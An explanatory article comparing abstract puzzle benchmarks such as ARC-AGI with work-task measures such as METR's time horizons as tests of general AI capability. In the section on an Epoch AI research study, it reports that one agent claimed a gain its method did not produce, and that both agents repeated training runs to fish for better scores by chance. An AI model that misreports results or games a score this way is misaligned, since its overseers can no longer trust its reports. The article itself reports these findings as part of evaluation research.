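# The case that real-world work tasks, not puzzles or games, measure general AI capability

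## Puzzles, games and paid work as tests of AI

Developers, buyers and governments judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by their test scores. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For years, most benchmarks for language models were lists of questions with short answers. Many newer ones instead test agents, which are AI models with tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. An agent may take many steps towards a goal before anyone marks the result.

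A test score matters only as evidence of something else. Examiners set a written driving test to find out whether a candidate can drive, but someone who has memorised the question bank can get full marks and still drive badly. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the trait its makers say it measures. Researchers can check a test of a narrow trait, such as translating from German, against the real activity. Tests of general capability are harder to check because nobody can watch a system do everything, and because researchers disagree about what "general capability" means.

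Researchers have built two kinds of benchmark for general AI capability. One kind uses abstract puzzles and small games. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series by the AI researcher François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine whose intelligence is as general as a person's. The other kind uses work tasks, which are modelled on things people are paid to do, and graders mark the results.

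### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then one more input whose output the solver must draw. In an easy puzzle, the first input might be a green outline on a black background, and the output the same picture with the cells inside the outline turned yellow. The cells just outside the outline also touch green but stay black, so the rule can't be that all black cells next to green turn yellow. It could be that yellow fills the inside of any green shape. The second pair has two green shapes, one with a gap in its outline, and only the closed one is filled. The rule must therefore be to fill whatever green completely encloses. The solver applies this rule to the last input, a larger grid with several shapes, and draws the output, which is correct only if every cell is right.

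Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that each question teaches "a mini skill" and then has the solver demonstrate it. The designers try to ensure that nothing else helps. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the rules rest on "core knowledge", meaning ideas people are born with or learn very early, such as that objects hold together or that a shape has an inside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a system cannot retrieve the answer from memory, and a handful of examples is too little data for the statistical learning that works elsewhere. Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in one puzzle. People need about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle.

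The foundation wants puzzles that are easy for people, so it tests them on people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of version 1, and that together they solved every one. For version 2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles therefore describes people as a group. The average participant scored 66%, Kamradt said.

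### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle shows the solver all the evidence at the start, but in version 3, which the foundation released in March 2026, the player has to find it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of original games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. To avoid giving hints, the designers ban letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, and the convention that green means "go".

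A player begins by pressing a key and watching what changes. The player then works out which object the keys control and what blocks it, guesses what counts as winning, and plans how to get there. The foundation calls these abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

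ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one recorded run in which the model GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. A special setup let it write and run code. It began with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move, and used another program to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen.

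Version 3 also changes the scoring to depend on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a level the first time they see it. Finishing a game isn't enough, because a program that tries everything will sometimes finish. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, so the baseline is probably somewhat harder to match than the typical player's result. The count includes only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time and with any amount of computing.

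According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for a million steps and required that it clear no level beyond the tutorial.

### Current scores

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) reported that AI reasoning systems scored in single digits. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the best systems scored 0.26%. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 first on both, with 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

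For version 3, however, one score per model is not enough, because the foundation now uses two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the screen to the model and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard scores for three of the current leading models, shown in the last column below. The results page does not label its harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the Provider Adapter scores that Faisal reports.

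| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, results page | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | 99.09% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 97.46% | 49.8% |

Version 2 is therefore saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Version 3 is also saturated with the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the models' scores are still far apart and their order changes, with Claude Fable 5.2 eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2.

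OpenAI had raised the issue of the harness in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that keeps the model's reasoning and another that compresses long conversations. With both enabled, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official board had got past the first. The ARC Prize Foundation still reports both scores. It regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

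In September GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected that AI systems might finish the games, but only with far more trial and error than a person needs. The foundation now observes that once leading models have learned how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. It still does not call the result AGI, and Faisal reports that it plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. People disagree on what these scores show about a system's general capability.

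### Generality as efficient learning

The idea behind the puzzles comes from Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks, as quoted in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. This means how quickly the system learns new tasks, given what it already knows and has practised. Suppose two programs start with no built-in knowledge of chess and end up playing equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after two hundred. By Chollet's definition, the second program is much more intelligent.

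Chollet's paper turns this into a formula. For each task it takes the generalisation difficulty, which is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has met, and divides it by the sum of priors (what the system knew beforehand) and experience (the information it took in while learning):

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The formula then weights the result by the value of the skill reached and averages over tasks and ways of learning them. Chollet defines the quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that do certain jobs, and no general method can compute these lengths exactly. ARC-AGI is therefore a practical stand-in for the formula. Its designers keep priors small and equal for everyone, limit experience to a few examples or moves, and make every task new.

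The tasks in such a test must be new to the system. With unlimited training data, the foundation argues, developers can "buy" skill at any task they choose, and the score then reflects their spending and ingenuity more than the system's ability to learn. The foundation believes this has happened to its own puzzles. Although the official test puzzles are secret, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which the model's reasoning used ARC-AGI's number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

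### Generality as useful work

People who favour work tasks consider a system more general if it can do a wider range of useful work and complete longer jobs. Length matters because a job of several days requires the worker to plan, keep track of what is finished, and notice mistakes in time to fix them. They don't count practice on such tasks against a system, since accountants and surgeons also train for years and are still considered competent.

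Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, presented an early version of this view in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He recommended building general systems that people could teach as they teach a new employee, rather than writing a separate program for every job, which makes his view closer to Chollet's than the test's name suggests.

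OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because systems must outperform people rather than just do the work acceptably, but looser because they need not be able to do all of it. The Charter includes no method for measuring this. Researchers later developed measures, including the evaluation organisation METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks, and OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations.

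ARC Prize calls the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because skill at particular tasks depends heavily on prior knowledge and training.

### Two questions between the camps

The two sides disagree partly about which kind of test better predicts how a system will perform outside the test, and each claims this advantage for its own. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which are "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". The foundation also says that versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI signalled the arrival of reasoning models and then of coding agents. Supporters of work tasks expect a sample of work to predict other work because the two are alike. Researchers could settle the question by comparing many systems'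 scores on both kinds of test with the same systems' performance in jobs that neither test contains.

The other question is whether trained skill counts as general ability, which evidence can only partly settle. *ARC-AGI-3* grants that current reasoning models can automate any field, such as programming, where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. The foundation sees this as a limitation, since people can reason well about things they know little about. Someone who judges AI by work tasks can reply that a system that can automate enough of these fields is general for every purpose an employer has. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what "general" means. But they should also expect different results when a job changes, or when a new one appears for which no training data exist. If the foundation is right, a system with trained skills will do badly at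 such a job until developers pay for more data, whereas a person would learn the job by doing it.

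## The argument that puzzle tests track a narrow trait, and the replies

The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited leading models' low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as one reason to expect slow progress. In spring 2025, a few weeks after ARC-AGI-2 came out, a commenter replied that ARC results should hardly change a forecast of AGI unless the forecaster is "very confident in the importance of abstract shape rotation problems" for more concrete problems, or cares much more about some notion of intelligence than about automating intellectual work.

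The comment leaves out steps that other critics have supplied. The full argument is that all the items in one version of ARC-AGI belong to a single family of puzzle, that a score matters only if it predicts performance on something else, and that nobody has shown that ARC scores do. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the puzzles form a single family. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that a useful test must predict practical performance and present evidence that ARC does not. Pfister and Jud would reject much of the full argument, since they agree with Chollet that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills.

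### One family of puzzle

Pfister and Jud wrote their paper at Lab42, a research institute that hosted ARC competitions in 2022 and 2023. They point out that the rule behind every version 1 puzzle combines basic operations from a small set, such as mirroring the grid or recolouring an object. The examples show the correct outputs, so a solver can test a candidate rule before answering. A program can therefore try a huge number of combinations, keep one that reproduces all the examples, and apply it to the last grid.

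They argue that few real problems allow this. The solver must first find a useful way to frame most problems, whereas the ARC format fixes the frame in advance. Wrong guesses also tend to have consequences. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot can practice in a simulation, but only if its makers already know enough about the situation to simulate it.

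Trying many candidate solutions does work on the puzzles. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt describes having GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and choosing among them by whether they reproduced the examples. With some further tricks, he got half of the public test puzzles right. Pfister and Jud believe that OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it scored 87.5% at an estimated computing cost of $346,000, or $3,460 per puzzle. But another run of o3, costing about $20 per puzzle, scored 75.7%, so most of o3's success did not need search on the scale they criticise.

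Version 3 of ARC-AGI answers part of the objection, since the player has to discover the goal and wasted moves lower the score. A model must also learn the rules from its own moves, but once it has, it can still try out plans in code without lowering its score. Every game uses a coloured grid and a handful of controls, so version 3 is still a single family of puzzles, though a wider one than before.

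A narrow test can also be useful if it isolates an ability that general intelligence requires. An eye test covers very little of driving, but someone who can't read a number plate shouldn't drive. The people behind ARC make similarly modest claims for it. When Chollet presented o3's result, he wrote that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI", and Greg Kamradt has said that ARC-AGI-1 does not measure AGI. Another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argues that solving ARC-AGI-2 is necessary for AGI but may not be sufficient. On this reading, the test is informative mainly while systems fail it, and the leading models now pass.

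To broaden a narrow test, Pfister and Jud recommend a greater variety of new tasks rather than work tasks, so their criticism of ARC lends little support to tests built from familiar work. They outline a benchmark that would place each system in, say, ten simulated worlds it knows nothing about. In one it might control a robot that has to build housing on Mars, and in another it might use an alien body to make a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. Each system would enter each world only once and be scored on how efficiently it reached its goals.

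### The choice of tasks

In the forum discussion of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, other participants cited METR's finding that AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks. The post's author replied that such trends depend on which tasks researchers choose. The author argued that there was no such growth on tasks that leading models find hard, and that a chart of GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly a flat line. At the time, o3 scored about 3% on that benchmark.

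ARC-AGI-2 is now saturated, and the best models went from near-zero to high scores on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months. A commenter had warned that designers pick puzzles that current models fail, so a low score soon after release is weak evidence of what models will be able to do later.

Better evidence that the choice of tasks matters comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI capability. Progress on three of them sped up to two or three times the earlier rate when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use the results for training. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data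 from before the reasoning models. A steep trend on work tasks may therefore hold only for work that is easy to check. The same doubt applies to rising ARC scores, because a program can check a grid instantly.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A high puzzle score is good evidence of abstract reasoning only if the solver finds the kind of rule the designers intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models do this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the ARC format that covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce each answer grid and state the rule in words. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples,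 or wrong. For comparison, they used people's answers from an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fits all the examples but relies on numbers that are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

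When the models read the grids as numbers and could run code, o3 got 75.6% of grids right, against 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% for people. The gap between models and people is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, and because people saw pictures while the models read numbers. A model's stated rule might also differ from how it solved the puzzle, although the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

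When o3 received the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, it produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so its grid score understated how well it had grasped the rules.

The team also ran a small experiment on ARC-AGI. They replaced the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles otherwise unchanged. In two runs on version 1, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits but only 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On version 2, its score fell from about 23% to 16.8% in one run and 13.5% in the other. Training had apparently made the model better at puzzles written in digits, so training can produce some skill at puzzles just as it can produce skill at familiar work. But the model kept most of its version 1 score, so familiarity with the digit format explains only part of that score.

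### Predicting performance elsewhere

Dhar and colleagues charted models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 alongside their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Models with higher ARC scores did not reliably have higher ratings. They also charted scores on tests of question answering, coding and extracting information from text, and concluded that success on intelligence tests does not carry over to everyday uses of language models.

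However, a popularity ranking is a weak measure of how well a model does real work. Voters mostly see short exchanges rather than the results of a week's project. They often can't check the answers, and they may prefer a fluent or flattering reply to a correct one. The comparison therefore shows that ARC and LMArena measure different things, but not which one better predicts how well a model will do a job.

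ARC's defenders can also question whether a score ought to predict performance on today's work or on jobs that are new to the system. The formula that Dhar and colleagues propose for generality makes the disagreement easier to see:

generality of a model = its average performance over tasks drawn from Q

Performance on each task runs from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution giving how often each kind of task comes up. The mathematics doesn't determine which Q to use. Trained skill counts in full if Q describes the work people are paid for today, but it counts for much less if Q consists mostly of tasks for which nobody has collected training data, and the measure then moves closer to Chollet's.

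Dhar and colleagues add that two models can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some easy ones too. They therefore plot a model's success against task difficulty, and count the model as more general if its successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale. This measure works only for comparing models of similar strength, because a model that solves every task up to a higher difficulty has a wider spread and so would count as less general.

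### Scores that rise together

Even a narrow test could track general capability if scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, it is still 0.68. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks were positively correlated. Part of the agreement arises because newer models, trained with more computing power, beat older ones at almost everything, so any two tests that span several years will tend to agree.

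Epoch AI combines such scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index covers 264 models and draws on 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, METR's time horizons and GDPval. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that the best single weighted sum of benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variation between models. A second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most strongly, hence the title. Scores on tests that resemble work can therefore also differ from what a model's general capability would predict.

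Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all sorts of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Epoch AI slightly favours the contingent explanation, partly because developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries. If that is right, the common factor partly reflects what developers have invested in, and a high score on ARC or on a work test would be weak evidence of ability on tasks developers had neglected.

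It is less clear whether ARC follows the common factor. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, presents a statistical model that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one and includes groups of people among the test-takers. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 helped define an ability the analysts called fluid intelligence. Long tasks, including the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, defined another, called agentic capabilities. The four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

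This suggests that puzzles and long work tasks each provide information that the other doesn't, but the data are sparse: the analysts had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs agreed on the same four abilities only after the analysts assumed that experts do at least as well as less skilled people and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. People also tend to find ARC easy and expert science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Including people may therefore have made the puzzles look more distinct than they would among AI models alone.

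The common factor is also an imperfect guide to job performance. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the index's top two models both fell short of its employee standard.

### A new problem in real research

A test can combine the novelty that ARC's designers want with the realism of paid work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which AI agents tried to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch measured their results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. They had to think of ideas,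 write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques. On a more generous reading, it achieved 35%, but its method also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although it claimed a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

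These results fit ARC Prize's expectation that trained systems will struggle with jobs they have no training data for. But they come from a single research problem, and an agent can fail at research because it lacks new ideas or because it carries out its ideas badly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, and neither fully matched its result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory.

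With the Provider Adapter, Astra also played most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the human baseline. It learned these unfamiliar games efficiently but could not fully carry out a research project whose answer it partly knew. Results from one model on one project can't show how well ARC scores predict work in general, but they offer a more direct comparison than a popularity ranking does.

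### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take neither side in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of human test results. They test ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

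Puzzles like ARC's would fit under on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out hidden rules and planning, so they could account for at most a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for this ability but none for storing new long-term memories. A puzzle score would not reveal that weakness, and neither would a short work task that supplies all the necessary information at the start, even though an employee needs to remember what happened last month.

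Hendrycks and colleagues aim to identify human-level rather than "economy-level" AI, and they don't offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. A system could do well on all ten abilities and still lack the specialist knowledge an employer needs, while one with no long-term memory could automate many short tasks. The researchers chose to weight the abilities equally rather than deriving the weights from evidence, and a theory based on how abilities vary among people may not describe how they vary among machines.

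## How METR measures AI by the length of tasks it can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why. Leading models already outperformed experts on most exam-style questions, yet no agent could carry out a substantial project alone or even reliably do the work of a remote assistant.

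An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The task has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which do not make a thousand-hour task because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

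### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a program to convert it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

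METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. A program scored the attempts, and the researchers converted the scores to success or failure.

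Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and it gives exactly 50% when t equals h. With natural logarithms, the same curve has a form that is easier to calculate with:

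odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4.

For example, METR first put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. At the 80% point, (137 ÷ 25)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.815. The odds of success on an eight-hour task are then (137 ÷ 480)^0.815, or 0.36, so GPT-5 could be expected to finish about 26% of tasks that fill a working day.

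The curve shows an average over tasks of the same length, which can differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Reading the number

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also a poor guide to work outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

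The professionals METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer or new hire would be. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters using a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so a job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

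Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. In the 2025 study, the models' 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as their 50% horizons, though both grew at nearly the same rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because a few faulty tasks would make it unusable. METR (2026) points out that if 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

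Very long horizons are also hard to interpret because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve collaboration. METR leaves open whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the original study, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed attempts to see what had changed. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, but OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Part of the growth therefore came from agents recovering better from their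 mistakes.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the measured speed of progress depends somewhat on which tasks the suite includes.

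The table shows estimates from the enlarged suite. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 min to 6.9 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
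| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite had few hard tasks left. When an agent solves nearly every task, its few failures give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

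Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the trend to predict the longest horizon at the end of 2026. In mid-January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", although she did not take the 12 hours literally.

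METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), who cites The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the upper end of Cotra's January range, though the tasks have changed since then. If that pace continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that models would reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

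Models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one test, METR had them design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another test, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers find it harder to train models for such work because success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

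METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone when it assesses a new model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own, including one in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Two months later, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose success can be checked quickly and automatically. It based this judgement mainly on one machine-learning task and on what Anthropic had told it.

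### Hours as a scale of difficulty

On METR's curve, each doubling of the time a task takes people counts as an equal step in difficulty. In the 2025 study, the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But a task can take a person a long time without being hard for a machine.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The two Berkeley statisticians took results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. They then used these estimates to work out how difficulty rises with human time, without assuming a straight line.

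Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, though it was close to METR's line elsewhere. A tenfold jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's, from early 2025, was about an hour, so the chart overstates the progress between them. The revised curves were also better than METR's at predicting results that the statisticians had held back. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

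The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for this. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which leaves out people who found a task too hard. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that changes all human times by the same proportion also changes every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

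One possible bias would not cancel out this way. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

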